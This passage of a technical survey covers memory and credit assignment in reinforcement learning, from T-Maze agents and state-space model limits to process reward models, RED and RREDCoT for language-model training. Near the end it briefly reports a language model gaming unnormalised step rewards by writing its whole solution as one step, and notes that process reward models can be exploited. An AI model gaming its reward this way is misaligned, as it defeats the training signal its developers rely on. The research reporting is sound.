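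Ni and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning, using either an LSTM or a small GPT-2 transformer that received the full history, with ten random seeds each. In the Passive T-Maze, transformer agents solved the task at every memory length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps and did worse than the best memoryless policy. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps. More layers helped up to about that length but not beyond it.

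Results were less clear on *Passive Visual Match*, a version of the passive task with images. The agent sees a colour, collects apples, and then must choose the matching colour from three. In long episodes, transformer agents chose correctly only slightly more often than LSTM agents, and both were close to the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The transformer agents collected many more apples, so their higher returns didn't come from remembering the colour.

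Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-term credit assignment. Their evidence is that the transformer agents had enough memory for the passive maze and could reach the junction in the active one. But the two mazes differ in more than delay. Suppose an agent that has seen the signal follows it with probability $m$. In the active maze, stepping left first earns $m$ on average, and going straight to the junction earns 0.5. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the signal has $m=0.5$, so stepping left has no advantage, immediate or delayed. The agent can learn to use the signal only in episodes where it happened to step left, whereas every episode in the passive maze contains the signal.

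Reward redistribution wouldn't break this loop by itself. RUDDER rewards a step for raising the predicted return, and seeing the signal doesn't raise the expected return of an agent that ignores it. However, the loop exists in short mazes too, where agents did better, so the length of the delay must also contribute to the failure.

Later work showed that long memory doesn't require attention. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the two passive tasks with a *linear recurrent unit* (LRU), a recurrent network that updates its memory without a nonlinear function. The LRU performed about as well as the transformer in the T-Maze, better than it in Passive Visual Match, and far better than the LSTM in both. Training can set how much of a memory entry the LRU keeps at each step. An entry that keeps 99% of its value per step is almost gone after 1,500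 steps, but one that keeps 99.9% still has 22% left.

### A switch that every press flips

Remembering a signal is a simple form of memory because the stored information never changes. In the Push Switch dataset of Early and colleagues, each press of a button flips a hidden switch, so the switch's position depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd or even (its *parity*). Looking up one past event isn't enough to determine the position, because every press affects it.

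A recurrent network can follow the switch with two units. Let $x_t$ be 1 for a press and 0 otherwise, and let $s_t$ be the switch's position:

$$a_t=\max(0,s_{t-1}-x_t),\qquad b_t=\max(0,x_t-s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=a_t+b_t.$$

If the switch is on, pressing the button sets both units to 0 and turns the switch off. If the switch is off, pressing the button sets $b_t$ to 1. If nobody presses the button, $s_t$ does not change. These rules work for episodes of any length.

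A *linear state-space model* gives up the nonlinear function inside the update, which makes it much easier to train on all steps in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write its general form as

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t.$$

In the model S4, $A_t$ is the same at every step. In Mamba, $A_t$ depends on the input and is diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1. So each entry of the memory can shrink or stay the same before the new input comes in, but it can't change sign.

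If somebody presses the button at every step, a memory with a retention of 0.5 and an input of 1 goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. After enough presses, consecutive values become identical at the computer's limited precision, although the switch keeps flipping. With a retention of 1, the memory counts the presses, but the count eventually exceeds the largest number that the computer can store exactly. Further layers don't help, because by then their input no longer changes.

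A retention of −1 solves the problem if the model applies it only on steps with a button press. The memory then alternates between 1 and −1 with each press and otherwise stays the same. If the retention were −1 at every step, the sign would flip even without a press.

In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn classify Mamba as a non-negative model for the reason above. According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), they prove that non-negative models can't compute parity at every length with finite precision, and that diagonal models with a fixed $A$ can't either, even if $A$ can have negative entries. But non-negative models can handle every *star-free* task, a class that excludes this kind of repeated counting. Checking whether the agent has ever picked up a key is a star-free task, so Mamba can represent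 the hidden state of the Key task but not the state of a switch in an episode of unlimited length.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the range of retention in Mamba and another linear model, DeltaNet, to negative values, and both then learned parity. Negative values are not enough to track a dial with three positions, because three presses must bring it back to the start and the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself. A rotation by 120 degrees does return to the start after three steps, but it needs at least two entries of memory that mix with each other.

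The switch is hard for a transformer for a different reason. Attention takes a weighted average over the steps, so one press among many changes the result very little, even though it flips the correct answer. With equal weights, going from seven to eight presses in 10 steps raises the average from 0.7 to 0.8, but going from 700 to 701 presses in 1,000 steps raises it only from 0.700 to 0.701.

Lu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about agents, using a lemma Hahn published in 2020. By this lemma, changing a single early input changes the transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by the sequence length. The rest of the agent computes its action values from that output. If this part can magnify differences only by a fixed factor, the values for odd and even counts become nearly equal in long episodes, so the agent can't solve parity for episodes of unlimited length. Lu and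 colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theorem. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value only needs to rank the actions correctly, however small the difference in value, and in 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises parity in this sense.

### Shuffled cups

Some hidden states are harder to track than the state of a switch. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, somebody swaps pairs of cups many times, and the agent earns a reward for picking the cup with the ball. The hidden state is the ball's position, and the effect of each swap depends on where the ball is.

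Merrill and colleagues study the general version, which asks for the positions of all five objects. They show that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can compute only functions in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of reasonable size that have counting gates and the same number of layers for any input length. Parity is in this class, but tracking five shuffled objects isn't, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, using a stricter definition of the class.

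A recurrent network with a nonlinear update can track the objects with one layer, because it can store the current arrangement and apply one swap at a time. A linear model can do this too if each input selects a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. For example, the matrix for swapping the first two cups exchanges the first two entries of $h$. Merrill and colleagues call their version IDS4. In *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fan, Chi and Rudnicky use input-dependent matrices made of smaller blocks, a compromise between diagonal and full matrices.

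These limits also apply to reward models. If the treasure's value depends on a switch, a sequence reward model must track the switch to score the treasure correctly, and not every sequence model can. But the results concern episodes of unlimited length. With at most 20 steps, there are only 21 possible counts of presses, and any of these architectures can tell them apart if it is large enough.

### What training finds

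To test learning, Merrill and colleagues gave each model a sequence of operations and asked for their combined effect after every step. They used three sets of 60 operations. The first consisted of turns of a dial with 60 positions. The second consisted of rearrangements of five objects and counts as hard in the theory. The third combined rearrangements of four objects with turns of a five-position dial and is inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

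One-layer recurrent networks and one-layer IDS4 models learned all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences of rearrangements grew longer, even with four objects, where the theory doesn't rule out a fixed number of layers. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether these architectures can't represent a solution or training doesn't find it. S4 and Mamba usually needed no more layers than the transformer, and often fewer, so models with similar theoretical limits can differ in practice.

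These models received a correct label at every step, whereas an agent has to learn from its reward. Lu and colleagues built a task in which the agent sees a string of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and then must accept or reject the string. It earns a reward of 1 for the right answer and nothing before that. When the right answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, the task combines a hidden switch with a delayed reward.

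The LSTM, the LRU and the transformer all learned short strings. On longer strings, the LSTM did best and the transformer worst. In plots of the models' internal vectors for strings of 25 symbols, the LSTM's and LRU's vectors formed separate groups for odd and even counts. The transformer's vectors differed almost only by the current symbol, which suggests that it didn't track whether the count was odd or even at each step, but computed the answer only at the final step. The transformer did reasonably well in another task, where the agent only had to compare the first symbol with the last.

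The LRU succeeds at parity on strings of 25 symbols, even though its retention doesn't depend on the input. The negative result for fixed diagonal models probably covers the LRU, but it applies only when the length is unlimited, which is far more demanding than 25 symbols. Lu and colleagues say that the LRU has no theoretical guarantee for tasks of this kind.

The researchers also tested agents that controlled simulated robots and saw only positions or only velocities. The table gives scores averaged over five seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

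| Task | LRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, positions only | 147.9 | 184.1 | 23.8 |
| Ant, positions only | 81.2 | 5.7 | 38.2 |
| Average of eight tasks | 88.2 | 74.6 | 39.3 |

The LRU beat the transformer on all eight tasks. The paper claims the same for the LSTM, but its scores show the LSTM ahead on only five. When the agents could see everything, the three architectures performed similarly, so the gap comes from having to infer missing information.

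Transformers may still be able to represent the missing information. A robot's velocity is roughly the difference between its last two positions, which attention can easily compute. Ni and colleagues give these tasks a memory length of 2 for this reason. They had found the same weakness on the same benchmark, and describe it as a need for more training data. Lu and colleagues argue that more data wouldn't be enough in general. Their parity theorem supports this for long strings, but not for robots whose velocity can be estimated from two observations.

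### Testing memory and delay separately

*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that increases the demands on memory without making the underlying decisions harder. It defines the *memory demand structure* at each point in an episode as the set of past moments needed to predict the next observation and reward. Two tasks can have the same memory length but different structures. In a T-Maze, one early moment matters for the final reward, whereas in other tasks every recent moment matters.

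One family of tasks hides the state by mixing it with the previous one. With $z_t$ as the observation and $s_t$ as the true state,

$$z_t=s_t+w\,s_{t-1}.$$

An agent can recover the state by subtracting what the past contributed, which gives $s_t=z_t-wz_{t-1}+w^2z_{t-2}-\dots$. The best achievable return is therefore the same as before. With $w=0.5$, an observation from ten steps ago has a weight of about 0.001 in this sum, so the agent can ignore it. With $w=0.9375$, its weight is about 0.52, so the agent has to remember much more.

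Another family delays the reward. At step $t$, the agent receives the reward it earned at step $t-k$, and any outstanding rewards arrive at the end. If the original rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1 and the delay is two steps, the agent receives 0, 0, 1 and 2. The current state and action no longer determine the reward the agent receives, but the best policy is the same as without the delay and needs no memory. Wang and colleagues describe this family as a test of forgetting, because a network with memory has to learn to disregard the past.

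Agents trained for a million steps, with ten seeds per setting. In one task, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and earns a reward of 1 for naming which of eight intervals contains it. When the observations mixed in the previous number, agents did worse as its weight $w$ grew. When the rewards were delayed, agents did worse as the delay grew, and the networks with memory did no better than a network without it. The length of the delays is unclear because the main text gives them as $k$ steps and an appendix gives them as $8k$.

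While an agent waits for the reward for its latest answer, it receives rewards for earlier answers, which act as noise. A value network with a memory of those answers could have reduced this noise by predicting their rewards and subtracting them, much as the history term of Han and colleagues does. The agents apparently didn't learn to do this from their standard training. A per-instance reward model would fit the structure of the task, since each answer has its own reward and the total is the sum of those rewards.

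In CartPole, however, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, performance didn't fall steadily as the delay grew, and agents with memory still found a nearly optimal policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that CartPole may be naturally robust to delayed rewards because it is a continuous control task.

A third family compared types of memory. Each new observation was the fractional part of the sum of the previous $k$ observations, and the agent had to predict the interval of the next one. Performance fell as $k$ rose. A simple recurrent network did as well as an LSTM or slightly better on this rule, but the LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory, did clearly better on a more complicated rule that used squares of the observations.

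### Borrowing the reward model's memory

The agents in this section have to learn both their policy and what to keep in memory through the same training. Early and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the hidden state of their LSTM reward model, which they train on labelled trajectories.

This could help in the Active T-Maze. A reward model can learn from a random agent's trajectories that the final reward depends on whether the chosen goal matches the signal, if some of them include the signal. Its hidden state must then retain the signal until the end of the corridor. An agent that receives this hidden state at the junction can learn to choose correctly whenever it has stepped left to see the signal. From then on, seeing the signal raises the expected return from 0.5 to 1, and a method like RUDDER could move that gain to the beginning of the episode. Ni and colleagues tested only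 agents that learned their memory from the task's own rewards, so their results don't show whether this would work at 250 steps.

The method can fail when the policy needs information that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose an agent balances a pole, observes only its angle and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is nearly upright. The angle determines the reward, so a per-instance reward model is exact and a sequence reward model doesn't need to store anything from earlier steps. The policy also needs the direction in which the pole is moving. Two successive angles are enough to determine it, but the agent needs its own memory to store the earlier one.

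## Reward models for language models

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in most training the score comes only after the last token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths. A school maths problem takes 200 to 800 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take 30,000. An agent that fixes bugs in real software may use tools over 100 turns and process 500,000 tokens before its result is scored.

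When the model only writes text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so it leaves nothing out. The policy reads all of it and so has the memory that many of the robot policies lacked. But because the state is the entire history, almost every state is new. A reward model can generalise only if it learns which parts of the text matter, and researchers use a transformer to learn this.

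### The same credit for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the most popular training method, according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same credit, $\hat A_i$. If two of eight responses are correct and score 1, each token in those two gets 0.75 and each token in the other six gets −0.25. (A common version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores.)

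This practice is a form of Monte Carlo learning and relies on averaging, so it doesn't assume that all tokens contributed equally. A phrase that makes no difference appears in correct and incorrect responses alike, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel over many responses, while a decisive step appears mostly in one kind or the other. The practice therefore assumes that there are enough responses for the rewards and penalties on irrelevant tokens to cancel.

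Zhang considers this workable for shorter reasoning tasks but not for long tasks with tools, where one wrong tool call on the third turn gives dozens of later, correct actions the same penalty. How fast the problem grows with task length is uncertain. Zhang estimates in one place that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio for each action about 100 times worse, but writes elsewhere that no universal multiplier exists.

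### What each reward model can see

An *outcome reward* is a score for the complete response. It can come from a program that checks only the final answer, or from an *outcome reward model* that takes the whole response as input. According to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), early outcome reward models were trained only on labels for final answers.

A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the model computes a step's score from the problem and all the steps so far, but not from later ones. The score estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total process reward as

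$$R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(x,z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $z_{1:t}$ are the steps up to step $t$. A per-instance model would have only $z_t$ in place of $z_{1:t}$. A process reward model is therefore a sequence reward model, although it outputs one score per step. The same is true of the transformer that Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, train to predict the final reward after every token.

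Rewards that judge each step on its own are rare. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) includes one for a task in which the model writes a path through a network to a target. The process reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every move between unconnected points. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole path is valid and 0 otherwise. A path that reaches the target with two invalid moves gets a process reward of −1 and an outcome reward of 0, but both rewards rank valid paths highest. Each move can be checked separately in this task because its validity doesn't depend on the moves before it.

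Researchers also need an aggregation rule to turn step scores into one number for the whole response. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the minimum, the last score and the average. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, these give 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. If the scores are summed, a language model can offset a bad step with many safe ones. To prevent this, the PURE method that Zhang describes values a partial solution by the worst step still to come.

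### A step that depends on an earlier one

Consider this problem: a box holds 20 marbles, with four more red than blue, and the question is how many are red. A solution might begin in any of these ways:

| First step | Second step | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Let x be the number of red marbles | x + (x − 4) = 20 | yes |
| Let x be the number of red marbles | x + (x + 4) = 20 | no |
| Let x be the number of blue marbles | x + (x − 4) = 20 | no |
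| Let x be the number of blue marbles | x + (x + 4) = 20 | yes |

Each equation is correct after one definition and incorrect after the other. Together, the two correct beginnings contain the same four steps as the two incorrect ones, so no sum of independent step scores can rank both correct beginnings above both incorrect ones. The same limit applies in the two-action task of Abel and colleagues. Showing the model the problem along with each step doesn't help, because the problem is the same in all four cases. A process reward model can compare the equation with the definition.

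In the third case, the next step might be "so x = 12", which follows correctly from the wrong equation. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an *accumulation error*, a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise. A model that estimates the chance of a correct final answer might output 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three steps. The third score is low even though the third step added no mistake. The changes in score locate the mistake at the equation, where the score falls by 0.8, and not at the third step, where it stays the same.

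A check of the final answer could miss the mistake. If the solution then reports 12 as the number of red marbles, even though x was the number of blue ones, the two errors cancel and the answer is right.

A reward model that can read the context doesn't necessarily use all of it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from the input to trained reward models changed their scores relatively little, while removing the last steps often changed them more. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model to judge whether steps fit their context, rather than whether each is correct in isolation, and reports better results outside mathematics.

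### Token rewards from an existing reward model

*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission, introduces RED, a method that needs no new reward model. In ordinary training from human preferences, a reward model reads a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and outputs one score at the end. RED takes a score from the same model after every token, and the token's reward is the change:

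$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

This method applies RUDDER's difference rule with a ready-made reward model in place of the LSTM. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins "Yes, Walter Elias Disney" and scores 0.8. Its first four words get rewards of 0.40, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10, and the remaining tokens get a total of 0.19.

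The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Every response to the same prompt has the same prompt score subtracted, so the subtraction doesn't change which response is best. The rewards from a given token onwards add up to the final score minus the score just before that token. If the prompt alone scores 0, the rewards from "Yes" onwards add up to 0.8, and those from "Walter" onwards add up to 0.4. With a single reward at the end, both sums would be 0.8.

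The paper calls these rewards non-Markovian because each depends on two successive stretches of text. But the longer stretch contains the shorter one, so the state and action determine the reward if the state is the full text.

A more serious concern is that the reward model learned only from comparisons of complete responses, so training never directly checked its scores for partial ones. The same gap caused the very inaccurate step rewards of Early and colleagues' Embedding Space LSTM. The problem should be milder here because responses vary in length. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) directly tests the differences between scores of successive partial responses by using them to classify individual reasoning steps as right or wrong.

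The RED experiments used LLaMA-7B and the newer LLaMA3-8B. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Task and model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, LLaMA | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Answering questions, LLaMA3 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
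| Summarising, LLaMA | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Summarising, LLaMA3 | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |

RED clearly helped the older model. With LLaMA3, the margin of wins over losses barely changed for questions (from 12.5 to 13 points) and fell slightly for summaries (from 59.5 to 57).

RED leads more consistently on the reward model's own scores, but the LLaMA3 scores are identical for the two tasks, which is probably a copying error. In a small test, 20 people chose the best of several responses to each question. They chose RED's answers 42% of the time and ordinary PPO's 23.5% of the time. For summaries, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%.

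On the question-answering task, RED also moved the language model further from its starting point, so some of its advantage may come from larger updates instead of better credit assignment. Still, how the score is divided seems to matter, because a rival method that divides it according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO at answering questions with both models. The researchers warn that RED isn't designed to give accurate rewards for steps of reasoning.

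### Segment rewards for reasoning

RREDCoT, which Ielanskyi and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant for long reasoning. It also adapts RUDDER, but replaces the LSTM with the language model being trained. The method first splits the reasoning at line breaks and similar markers. It then merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy, where the model was least uncertain about what to write, until a chosen number of segments remains.

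After each segment, the method computes two probabilities under the language model: $P$, for the reference answer if the model had to answer at that point, and $V$, for a reference solution. It doesn't have to generate any new text for this. A segment's raw credit is the change in $P$ plus the change in $V$. With made-up numbers:

| Point in the reasoning | $P$ | $V$ | Raw credit of the segment |
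|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| After segment 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After segment 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| After segment 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The method then rescales these credits and multiplies them by the response's advantage. The response's total return stays the same only if the rescaled credits add up to 1. The main experiment used the L1 norm, which divides each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values. That sum is 1 here, so the credits stay at 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6 and add up to 0.8. RUDDER's guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply when some segments have negative credit.

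Taken literally, the formula also gives responses that score below average a negative advantage, so the segment that most raised the likelihood of the reference answer gets the largest penalty. A second, smaller experiment avoided this problem by using the model's own answer in place of the reference, so that the penalty falls on segments that lead to a wrong answer.

In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. They sampled eight answers to each test question. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

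| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests, but the differences are small. Each year's AIME test set has only 30 questions, so the gap is four answers out of 240 on AIME 2025 and 14 out of 240 on AIME 2024.

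In this comparison, RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO. With that much computation, GRPO could have trained for roughly 750 to 1,000 steps. RREDCoT also used a reference solution, which GRPO doesn't need, so its lead could come from the extra information as well as from the way it divides the reward.

A more direct way to estimate a segment's contribution is to let the model finish the response many times from each point and count the successes. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed 100 GPU-hours to do this for 30 questions with up to 40 segments each. RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with these estimates, especially towards the end of the reasoning.

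### Agents that use tools

Tool use reintroduces hidden state, because an agent sees the result of a database query but not the database itself. Even a reward model that reads the whole transcript may therefore lack information it needs. Zhang proves that a transcript may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose a server is busy half the time, and an agent uses tool A when it is busy and tool B when it is idle. The agent always succeeds, but the transcript doesn't record the server's condition. If A would also have worked on the idle server but B would have failed on the busy one, A is the better choice on average. If B would have worked on both and A only on the busy one, B is better. The transcripts are the same in both cases, so remembering more of them doesn't help, but restoring the server to its earlier condition and trying the other tool would distinguish the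 cases.

Some methods for tool-using agents come close to per-instance credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which groups actions taken in the same state during different attempts and compares how those attempts turned out. The implementation in *PGPO* (2026) treats two states as the same if their current observations match exactly, regardless of what happened earlier. Zhang reports that GiGPO beat matched GRPO baselines on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

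Ignoring the history can mislead such a comparison. Take four visits to the same page of search results:

| Earlier in the attempt | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing opened yet | open the first item | success |
| nothing opened yet | go to the next page | failure |
| first item opened and rejected | open the first item | failure |
| first item opened and rejected | go to the next page | success |

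Each action succeeds half the time, so comparing them based only on the page shows no difference. The history shows which action is better in each of the two situations. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) identifies this problem but finds that steps with the same state and history are rare, so it combines comparisons that require different amounts of shared history.

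*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that comparing only steps with identical histories leaves 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld with no signal from comparison. For those steps, its method uses estimates of how promising each state is, based on the outcomes of other attempts.

Evidence on very long tasks is scarce. According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely need 50 to 100 or more. A method called CARL updates the agent only on the actions where it was most uncertain. In tests on questions that require combining several facts, it matched full training with 72% fewer updates. The agent still has to complete each attempt before learning from it, so the number of attempts did not necessarily fall by the same amount.

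### Do step scores beat final scores?

Early results on step-level supervision were mixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites 2024 work by Lightman and colleagues in which step-level supervision improved mathematical reasoning. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* cites a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues in which training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps.

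*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares outcome rewards with process rewards by training small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 33.1% before training, 53.8% after training with outcome rewards and 63.7% with process rewards. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward reached 61.1%, but the reverse mixture reached only 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone. If step scores only add useful information, including a few of them shouldn't lower accuracy, so results may vary a lot between training runs or the two rewards may interfere with each other. The accuracies don't account for the resources needed to score the steps.

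*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, between two methods that both use rubrics to judge responses. Giving credit to the relevant steps instead of the whole response raised average accuracy by 3.57 points, to 72.53. A standard method without rubrics reached 67.26.

The same paper also shows that step scores can backfire. When the step scores were not normalised across responses, accuracy collapsed to 56.76 and the language model wrote its whole solution as a single step. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that trained process reward models can be biased or exploited, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to exploit.

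*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports that none of the many kinds of process reward it tried gave a useful signal. The experiments covered two datasets and models of three sizes. The researchers split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the pieces with a language model, fixed rules or measures of uncertainty. Even a plausible reward worked differently for linear algebra than for logical inference.

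Few studies settle whether scoring each step is worth the extra resources. Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment in full. Forty compared their method with one that scores whole attempts, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 10 estimated uncertainty from repeated training runs. No paper systematically shows whether a fixed amount of computation is better spent on more attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with precise credit. Zhang guesses that more attempts may be better for short reasoning tasks, and precise credit for long tasks that use tools.

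### A reward model that sees only one step

In nearly all these comparisons, both the process and outcome reward models are transformers that read the preceding text. The comparisons test where to assign the score and how to divide it, not whether the reward model needs memory. A process reward model beating an outcome reward model is not evidence for per-instance scoring, because process scores also depend on earlier steps.

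A direct test would be to train two copies of a process reward model on the same labels, one given all the earlier steps and the other given only the problem and the current step. Researchers could then train a language model on each copy's scores. Removing the earlier steps from the input of a model trained with them would not be equivalent, because that model never learned to score steps without them.

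The step-only version might do better than the marble problem suggests, because written steps often restate what they depend on. If the second step reads "since x is the number of red marbles, x + (x − 4) = 20", a model can judge it without seeing the first. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* deliberately extracts the earlier statements that each step relies on before checking for errors, which amounts to state augmentation in words. Finding the right premises still requires reading the earlier steps.
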